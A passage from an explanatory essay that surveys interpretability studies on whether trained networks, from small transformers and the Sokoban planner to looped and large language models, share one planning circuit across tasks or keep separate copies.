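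Without a loop, sharing saves 1.7 million parameters. With a loop, the planners are so small that the adapters add more parameters than sharing saves. So a loop, by removing the need for copies across depth, can weaken the pressure to merge planners for different tasks. But it also makes recursion possible, which is a reason to expect broader planners. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

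### Facts stored twice

Wang, Yue and colleagues found duplication across depth in a small transformer that had to combine two facts (*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, 2024). For example, the network should use "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" to work out when Barack's wife was born. The researchers invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, then trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and on two-step questions built from 38,000 of them. The other 2,000 facts appeared only by themselves.

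The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, but up to that point its accuracy on new two-step questions had never exceeded 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as much training, it correctly answered almost all new questions built from the 38,000 practised facts. Its accuracy on questions built from the other 2,000 facts was still zero after 2 million training steps.

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to where the network stores its facts. The lower layers look up the first fact and find "Michelle". The signal has then passed those layers, so the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact, "Michelle was born in 1964". Training had stored a fact in the upper layers only if it had served as the second step in a training question.

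The researchers explain the late improvement by the efficiency argument that Varma and colleagues used for grokking. With 273,600 two-step questions in the training data, a network that memorises everything must store 313,600 items. A network that looks up facts in sequence stores all 40,000 facts in its lower layers and at most 38,000 of them again in its upper layers, for a total of at most 78,000. Stronger weight decay made the network switch to sequential lookup sooner. But even very strong decay couldn't reduce the total to 40,000, because the second lookup has to come after the first.

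These are copies of facts rather than of a search step, but the same constraint applies to a planner whenever one step needs the result of another. Steps that don't depend on each other can avoid it. When Wang and colleagues trained a network to compare two entities, for example by deciding which of two people is older, it looked up both ages at the same time in the same lower layers. It needed only one copy of each fact, and it could compare people whose ages had appeared in training only as separate facts. Similarly, a search that examines many options side by side could use one copy of the evaluation step for all of them, if the network has room to hold them at separate positions, and would need more copies only to look further ahead.

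*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why training doesn't fill in the missing copies. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just convert it into an output. The network gets these questions right, so no error causes training to store the fact in the upper layers. When the researchers trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal activations, the network became much better at the questions it had failed. The upper layers could evidently store the facts, even though ordinary training hadn't put them there.

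### Looking ahead in one forward pass

Networks without loops can learn to look ahead. In 2024, Erik Jenner and his colleagues found evidence of this in Leela, a strong chess network that can choose good moves in a single forward pass. Jenner described the work in an interview with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*. Leela is a transformer with one position for each square. The researchers selected puzzles in which the best move has one obvious reply and one clear follow-up, then tested whether information about the follow-up affected Leela's choice of first move.

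One attention head mainly carries information from the square where the follow-up move will land to the square where the immediate move will land. A single number in the head's attention pattern controls that link. Setting it to zero had a very large effect, while setting all the head's other numbers to zero had a small one. In positions where such small interventions worked, the probability of the best move often fell from 50% or 60% to about 10%. The interventions had no effect on some puzzles, which Jenner considered one of the main reasons for scepticism.

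Jenner said that the researchers don't understand the algorithm well. The network might start from a future checkmate and prepare for it, or it might compare its current options by what could follow each one. So the researchers can't tell whether successive layers contain copies of the same look-ahead step, and looking ahead to a single follow-up move may not require many copies. But the result is good evidence that gradient descent can build some look-ahead without a loop, so the objection under Hubinger's post is better read as a limit on how deep such a search can go.

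### The Sokoban planner

Recurrent networks reuse the same weights at each step. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) has 1.29 million parameters and learned by reinforcement learning, with no hand-written search. Before each move, it runs its three layers in order three times, so the signal passes through nine layers of computation with only three layers of stored weights. It also keeps its internal state from one move to the next.

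The researchers could give the network more time to compute by making it stand still at the start of a level. Six of these thinking steps add 54 layers of computation but no weights, and they let the network solve another 4.7% of levels, with the largest benefit on levels that have long solutions. The network had also learned to gain time on its own. It sometimes walked in circles without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though each step slightly reduced its reward. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. After the researchers adapted the network to larger boards, it solved one difficult level only when they gave it 128 thinking steps. An ordinary network would need 1,152 extra layers to do that much computation in sequence.

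Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network plans. Its internal state consists of channels, each of which is a grid with one number per square of the board. Many channels stand for a direction. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan as follows:

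1. It marks the first few squares of possible paths around the boxes and targets.
2. Small sets of weights called kernels extend the paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another path can form.
4. Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

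The same kernels act on every pass, so a longer path takes more passes but no more weights. When the researchers made these kernels 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing what the other 37 channels had stored cut it by 10.5%. In the slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the researchers also report that removing the negative numbers made the agent ignore a wall.

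Even this network has not reduced planning to one compact circuit. It has 20 channels for box movements alone, between three and six for each direction, and similar kernels recur across many of them. Some of this repetition is useful. For example, when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, long-term channels store the later move until the earlier one is finished. Other repetition follows from the network's design. The clearest sharing is built in, since the designers made the network reuse each kernel on every square and every pass. But the network can't rotate a kernel, so it has to learn separately how to extend a path to the right and how to extend it upward.

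The Sokoban network also does only one task, so it can't show whether a network would use the same planner for mazes and calendars. It may not search in the strict sense. The 2024 study found conclusive evidence that the network represents a plan and acts on it, but found no evidence that the network holds several plans at once or chooses between them by their value.

### Looped transformers

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, bring this kind of reuse to language models by feeding the output of a stack of layers back into the same stack. Wang and colleagues tried a simple version in which the upper four layers of their network shared weights with the lower four. The network then learned to combine facts it had seen only individually, though much more slowly than facts it had practised combining.

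*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared a four-layer stack that runs twice with an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does the same amount of computation. Only the looped network learned to combine the unpractised facts. Running the stack four times instead of twice cut the training needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to about 2,000.

They also trained looped networks on longer chains of facts, adding one fact at a time. One network needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four facts. After that, each extra fact took fewer than 8,000 training steps, up to chains of 22. This is what we would expect from Wentworth's argument from recursion, in which the hard part is learning a step that can take its own output as input, and longer problems then take little extra training.

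Running extra loops after training also helped some networks. A network trained with eight loops on chains of up to 12 facts could follow chains of up to 19 when it ran more loops. Networks trained with four loops or fewer did not benefit. Too many loops made the answers worse, which the researchers call overthinking, so a step that works ten times in a row may eventually stop working.

Zhang and colleagues took a network that runs its layers twice and tested it on invented symbols and on natural-language facts from Wikidata. In the table, "practised" facts appeared in two-step questions during training, and "unpractised" facts appeared only by themselves.

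| Network and data | Both facts practised | Only the first unpractised | Only the second unpractised | Both unpractised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 style, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama style, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

An ordinary GPT-2-style network stayed near chance on symbols whenever the second fact was unpractised, so looping helped a great deal. It did not solve the problem completely, and *DiscoLoop* (2026) likewise reports that a basic looped transformer remains far from perfect on unpractised facts.

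Zhang and colleagues also found that the loop changed how the network represents intermediate results. They compared the activations for "Michelle" as the result of a first lookup with those for "Michelle" as an input word, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The score was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one. Training brought the two into a common format because the architecture forced the second lookup to use the same weights as the first. The two-adder networks of Csordás and colleagues failed to learn this kind of routing. Nothing comparable to the loop forces a network to represent a maze and a calendar in the same format.

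A looped network may also use different circuits at different steps. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) points out that the same weights can carry out different operations because the network's internal state changes from one loop to the next. A looped network could hold two versions of a planning step and use one in early loops and the other in later loops. It could also hold one planner for mazes and another for meetings, with both available on every loop.

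Developers have begun to build larger language models this way. The primer *Looped Transformers* describes a 2025 model by Geiping and colleagues that improves with extra loops at inference time, and Ouro, a family of looped models with large-scale pretraining. According to Kohli and colleagues, a 2025 study by Saunshi and colleagues found that looped models had a stronger bias toward reasoning than ordinary models of the same effective depth, but were worse at memorising and predicting text. Saunshi and colleagues therefore proposed a penalty that makes the weights of certain layers similar but not identical. This could make copies of a circuit at different depths more alike, but the network would still have to store each one.

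### Written reasoning as a loop

An ordinary transformer can also reuse its weights by writing out its reasoning. It produces text one token at a time and runs all its layers again for each new token. If it writes "Michelle" after the first lookup, the name becomes input to the first layer, and the lower layers can look up her year of birth, so one copy of the facts is enough. If the model doesn't write out a result, later tokens can still read it through attention, but only in higher layers, so a result from layer 20 can't reach layer 5.

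*Iteration Head* (2024) compares the written tokens to the tape of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. A transformer that can write such a tape can solve a larger class of problems than one that must answer immediately. In a planner, one circuit could therefore choose a step, write down the new situation and run again, as many times as the text length allows. A commenter on *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk* suggested that long written reasoning might be a counterexample to the claim that these networks lack loops. The post's author agreed that language models can list options in writing, rank them and choose the best, but distinguished this from search inside a single forward pass.

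Writing may also make it easier for a model to use one planner for different tasks. When the model describes a maze and a calendar problem in words, both enter through the same input layer, and a written subproblem arrives in much the same form as one in the user's request. But the model doesn't have to share a planner between them. Every token runs through all the weights, including those of any separate maze and calendar planners, so the model can keep using a different planner for each kind of text.

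The order of training also matters. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that written reasoning steps are not available during large-scale pretraining, when a model acquires its core abilities. The model therefore has to predict much of its training text without first writing out the steps, so training favors any copies of a circuit at different depths that help it predict the text in one pass. If the model later learns to reason in writing through reinforcement learning at the usual low learning rates, weight decay will hardly shrink those copies, even if the written steps have made some of them unnecessary.

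## What has been found inside trained networks?

Researchers can measure how much circuitry different tasks share in a trained network, but the result depends heavily on the size of the parts they compare. Most of these studies use tasks that need no planning, so they provide only indirect evidence about shared planners.

### Large components overlap, neurons mostly don't

Li and Subramani compared circuits for addition, Boolean logic, filling in a name, copying a colour and two sets of school science questions. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever words mattered for the task.

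The six tasks could overlap in this way without sharing a computation. Each MLP block in this model has 8,192 neurons. If addition and name-filling each relied on 82 of them, chosen independently at random, the two tasks would have fewer than one neuron in common on average. A comparison of whole blocks would still count the block as shared, and deleting it would harm both tasks. A shared block may also do something that every task needs, such as turning words into a form that later layers can use.

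Tasks can also overlap because they produce the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse between two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no", and notes that the model might be reusing how it handles the answer rather than how it handles the evidence. Overlap between two planning tasks that both end in a numbered list of steps could have the same explanation.

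When circuits were made of large components, accuracy on a task differed by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method for finding circuits, between disabling the task's own circuit and disabling another task's. With single neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. Li and Subramani also disabled only the large components that one task used and another didn't. Disabling those used for addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For every other task, disabling its components harmed the remaining tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

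Comparing circuits neuron by neuron can understate how much two tasks share. Li and Subramani counted a neuron as part of a task's circuit if it was important in at least half the examples. With one method, those neurons made up only 3.9% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with 88.6% for large components. If different examples of addition have so few neurons in common, a low overlap between addition and logic is weak evidence that the two use separate routines. Features that a second network had learned to pick out gave similar results to neurons.

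They also followed one small model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training. The share of large components that recurred across examples of a task was highest in the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. We would expect this share to rise if training steadily consolidated each task's work into one compact circuit, although a model that learns to handle more varied examples may simply need more components.

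### Sharing within families of tasks

Larger models show a moderate amount of sharing. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. To find the neurons that matter for a task, they compared pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. They then replaced those neurons' activations with those from the other prompt and tested the model on all the other tasks.

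| Neurons disabled | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These groupings probably don't just reflect shared vocabulary. GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

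Formal reasoning covered arithmetic, logic and code, including sorting numbers and predicting what a program prints. Mathematics and code shared many more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning did. This is fairly good evidence that different tasks in one domain can share circuitry even at the level of neurons. But nine of the 20 formal tasks were arithmetic, and some of those used the same kinds of sum, written in digits in one task and in words in another, so near-duplicates raise the average overlap.

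None of the 46 tasks required planning a route or a timetable. A model might treat both as formal reasoning, or it might solve a maze with the neurons it uses for physical space. The researchers suggest that interference keeps the domains separate. That explanation would also apply to planners in different domains, but the researchers did not test it.

Sharing can also vary by layer. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classified the attention heads and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small by how many of 12 tasks they served. Nine attention heads, all in the first three of the model's 12 layers, served every task. Specialised units were mostly in the last five layers. As a check, the researchers restricted the model's internal signal to the directions associated with a set of units and measured the change in its margin for the right answer. Restricting the signal to the nine general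 heads' directions raised the margin on all 12 tasks, by between 0.86 and 4.51. Using the directions of two later heads raised it by 0.32 and 0.40 on two number-comparison tasks, but lowered it by 0.50 on the task of filling in a name.

This resembles the arithmetic networks of Shi and colleagues. A shared planner with its own routing would instead appear as common circuitry in the middle layers, but the method could assign a role to hardly any units in those layers of GPT-2 small. A shared planner was unlikely to form there, because the model is tiny and none of the tasks needed a plan.

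### A subroutine that two tasks share

An earlier study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), compared the circuits that GPT-2 medium uses for two tasks. One was the name task from the Mary and John example. In the other, a prompt lists three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one of them. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 attention heads, or 78%.

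The circuits for the name task and the colour task both start by detecting a repeated word, which is a name in the first task and an object in the second. Both end with "mover" heads that copy a word from the prompt into the answer. Between these steps, the name circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the movers away from the wrong name, while the colour circuit uses heads that steer them towards the object the question is about.

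The model chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they suppressed all the colours about equally. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads also responded as expected from the name task. This is much better evidence of a shared computation than the 78% overlap, because the researchers used knowledge of how a circuit works in one task to improve the model's performance on another. The original low accuracy looks like a routing failure, in which the model had a useful circuit for choosing among alternatives but didn't give it the right signal. Similarly, Llama could add months correctly and then fail to turn the sum back into a month.

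The sharing did not extend to every task. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for judging which of two numbers is greater had essentially no heads in common with the name circuit. The later study by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not group the name and colour tasks together in that smaller model. The six heads it identified as specific to names, which included movers, lowered the margin on the colour task by 0.53. The difference between models may arise because the smaller one is worse at the colour task, but it shows that sharing in one model is weak evidence of sharing in another.

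### Recurrent networks that reuse dynamics

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns in how a network's activity changes over time. In one such pattern, activity settles into a stable state that holds a memory. According to *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, they showed that a recurrent network trained on many tasks uses the same motifs in different tasks and at different stages of one task.

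In typical tasks of this kind, the network sees an angle, waits, and then reports either that angle or the opposite one. Both versions require it to remember the angle, so one memory motif could serve both. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes a set of 15 such tasks in which the network also receives a signal that identifies the current task. All 15 use the same few sensory inputs and the same three outputs. This overlap makes routing easy, whereas the network that learned two separate adders had different inputs and outputs for each sum. Motifs are also only parts of a computation, so two planners could share a memory motif but choose moves differently.

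To study how the prefrontal cortex plans, neuroscientists have trained recurrent networks on a task closer to search. The network moves around a grid where the reward on each square changes from moment to moment, so collecting a larger reward later sometimes requires giving up one now. After training, different groups of neurons represented the network's predicted position after one move, two moves and so on. The connections between successive groups closely matched which squares were adjacent on the grid. The network settles on a whole path at once instead of trying paths one after another, so it plans without searching in the strict sense.

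In a harder version, the walls changed on every trial while the weights stayed fixed. The network still did nearly as well as one trained on a single maze. It represented each possible move, and the input reporting the walls suppressed the moves they blocked. The same weights could therefore plan in many mazes, so the network, like the Sokoban one, had a retargetable planner for one kind of problem. Every maze arrived in the same format, so the experiment can't show whether the network would use the same planner for a problem in another format, such as a calendar.

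The same experiments count against a simple version of the compression argument. Training penalised large weights and high activity, yet networks trained only on easier tasks, with a fixed or moving goal, did not reliably learn the general method. They learned smaller methods that failed when rewards changed everywhere. The network trained on changing rewards could also do the easier tasks, but its method needed more neurons and connections. A general planner can therefore be larger than a narrow one, and these penalties then favour the narrow one unless training includes problems that only the general one can solve. The experiments don't show whether one general planner is smaller than *several* narrow ones combined.

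### Planning and backtracking in language models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if it internally represented a future word, and that representation both caused it to write the word and shaped the words leading up to it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is planning to write "accountant" should write "an" rather than "a".

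The largest model usually got "an" right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word, the models that had succeeded did worse on the "an" examples. When they strengthened those features in models that had failed, performance improved drastically.

With rhyming couplets, by contrast, features at the end of the first line represented the rhyme, and the models retrieved them near the end of the second line. When the researchers swapped in the features for another rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. But the rest of the new line led up to that rhyme no better than the original line did, so the models had chosen a rhyme without building the line towards it.

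Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the two tasks have distinct mechanisms, and that models acquire "piecemeal planning abilities", starting with those that are common in the training text and reduce the loss most. This is the most direct evidence against a single planner in a language model, but it is limited because choosing between "a" and "an" needs hardly any search, and larger models might plan more uniformly.

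*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a base model (one without instruction tuning) that held two plans at once. When it had to write the formula for the nth tetrahedral number, the model had features for both a correct and an incorrect continuation, and it followed the incorrect one. When the researchers suppressed the features for the incorrect continuation, the model wrote the correct formula. The instruction-tuned version planned only for the correct continuation. Tuning seems to have helped the model select a plan, which fits the evidence that later training mostly adjusts abilities a model already has.

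Reasoning models plan more visibly, writing out long solutions and sometimes abandoning one approach to try another, which researchers call backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) took one such model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged its activations from shortly before it backtracked, and subtracted its overall average. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations made it write words like "Wait" far more often.

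The researchers also calculated the direction from the original Llama model's activations on the same text. This version worked about as well in the reasoning model, but neither version caused backtracking in the original model. Fine-tuning apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

Ward and colleagues used prompts from ten categories, so the direction probably isn't specific to one subject. But they pooled the categories and did not test whether a direction found in one category works in another. They also saw the model backtrack when the direction was absent and continue without backtracking when it was present, so the direction is only one part of the mechanism.

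A direction related to confidence has a similar effect in other experiments on three reasoning models. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when the models' confidence was raised just after they proposed an answer, they made about four fewer further proposals and wrote 1,323 fewer tokens on average. In 84% to 89% of their solutions across five benchmarks, the models proposed only one distinct answer, although they repeated it five to nine times on average. Much of the apparent search in these solutions may therefore be a model rechecking the same answer.

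Some models reason in their internal states instead of in words, and these backtrack too. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that one such model switched from one settled answer to another on 32% of problems, and that its accuracy was 34% higher on those. In 72% of the switches, compared with 25% by chance, the model abandoned the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, so it was often correcting a plausible first guess.

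Even if one direction triggered backtracking in every subject, only the trigger would have to be shared. The model could still use different circuits in algebra and in scheduling to work out what to try next.

### One skull drawn in two halves

Kumar and colleagues give the clearest example of ordinary training splitting one concept into disconnected pieces. They compared two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows all of the network's behaviour. Each hidden unit's activations also form a picture, which makes it easy to see how the network builds up the image.

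The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. For the second, the researchers took the same architecture and trained it from random weights by gradient descent to copy the finished skull. The two skulls look the same, but the networks compute them differently. The bred network represents left-right symmetry in its early layers and then uses the same features for both halves. Changing some of its weights opens the mouth wider or closes an eye. The trained network computes the two halves separately through all 12 hidden layers, and they match only in the output. Changing its weights distorts the picture with no clear pattern. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with two other images, and gradient descent produced similarly fractured networks with ordinary ReLU units.

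Learning each half of the skull separately is much like learning addition twice, if we treat the halves as two tasks. To share features, the network would have to route a pixel on the left to the same units as its mirror image on the right. The bred network does this, so the architecture allows it, but gradient descent did not find that solution.

Gradient descent wasn't the only difference in this comparison. Picbreeder's visitors had no target image, and they may have kept symmetry early on because they found it attractive. Picbreeder also started with small networks and enlarged them gradually. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with its finished images as fixed targets, and it produced larger networks than the originals. This suggests that training towards a fixed target matters more than gradient descent itself.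 Language models also train towards a fixed target, so these differences give little reason to expect them to form shared circuits.

A more important limit is that each network learned only one picture. Once every pixel is right, the network gains nothing more from learning the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, eight and many more, to see whether it eventually learns that skulls are symmetric. Without that experiment, we can infer little from the skull about networks that learn thousands of related tasks.

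Kumar and colleagues' evidence for language models comes from behaviour. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but it got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that it used different circuits for the two. However, a single addition circuit could produce the same mistake if the network didn't route questions about animals to it reliably. GPT-4 got both right, but that doesn't show that its circuits had merged, because the network trained to draw a skull also produces the correct output while its circuits remain separate.

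They also suggest a cause much like the one behind the two adders: a language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it has to start predicting calculus before its arithmetic is good enough to reuse. Mazes, deliveries and meetings also appear together in the training text from the start, so no planner is fully developed before the others begin to form.

### Disable one planner and test the others

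The most direct test would be to find the circuit that a language model uses to plan in mazes, disable it, and measure how well the model can still plan deliveries and meetings. Researchers would also need tasks that require keeping track of a situation without planning, such as remembering which box holds a key.

| What the disabled circuit was | Mazes | Deliveries and meetings | Tracking without planning |
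|---|---|---|---|
| A planner shared by all three tasks | Much worse | Much worse | Little change |
| A planner only for mazes | Much worse | Little change | Little change |
| Shared machinery for tracking a situation | Much worse | Much worse | Much worse |

The last row is a real possibility. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) ran this kind of test on theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think) and pragmatics (working out what a speaker means). Disabling the parts that supported theory of mind had a similar effect on pragmatics, but also on keeping track of objects. The shared circuitry might therefore track the situation instead of reasoning about minds.

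The test would need other controls too. Disabling a large component would make almost any two tasks look connected, so the researchers should also disable random circuits of the same size and compare the damage. Redundant copies could hide a planner's importance, so they should check whether other parts of the model compensate. If the model plans in writing, they would also have to keep the circuit disabled for the whole solution, or the model might recover by planning the next step another way.

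Altering the circuit would be more convincing than disabling it. Suppose a maze and a delivery round have the same underlying layout, with each junction in the maze corresponding to an address on the round. Researchers could copy the planner's internal state from the maze problem into the delivery problem, as Feucht and colleagues did with sums. If the model then listed the addresses that correspond to the route through the maze, general damage could not explain the result, and the model would almost certainly be using the same planner for both tasks, or at least planners with the same internal format. Swapping states between several layers could help distinguish these two cases.

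As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on unrelated planning tasks in a language model, though it would be easy to miss one in such a large literature. The closest studies each did half of the test. Han, Andreas and colleagues disabled the neurons for each of 46 tasks and measured the effect on all the others, but none of the tasks required planning. Hanna and Ameisen found circuits for two kinds of planning, but their main experiments did not disable the circuits for one kind and measure the effect on the other.
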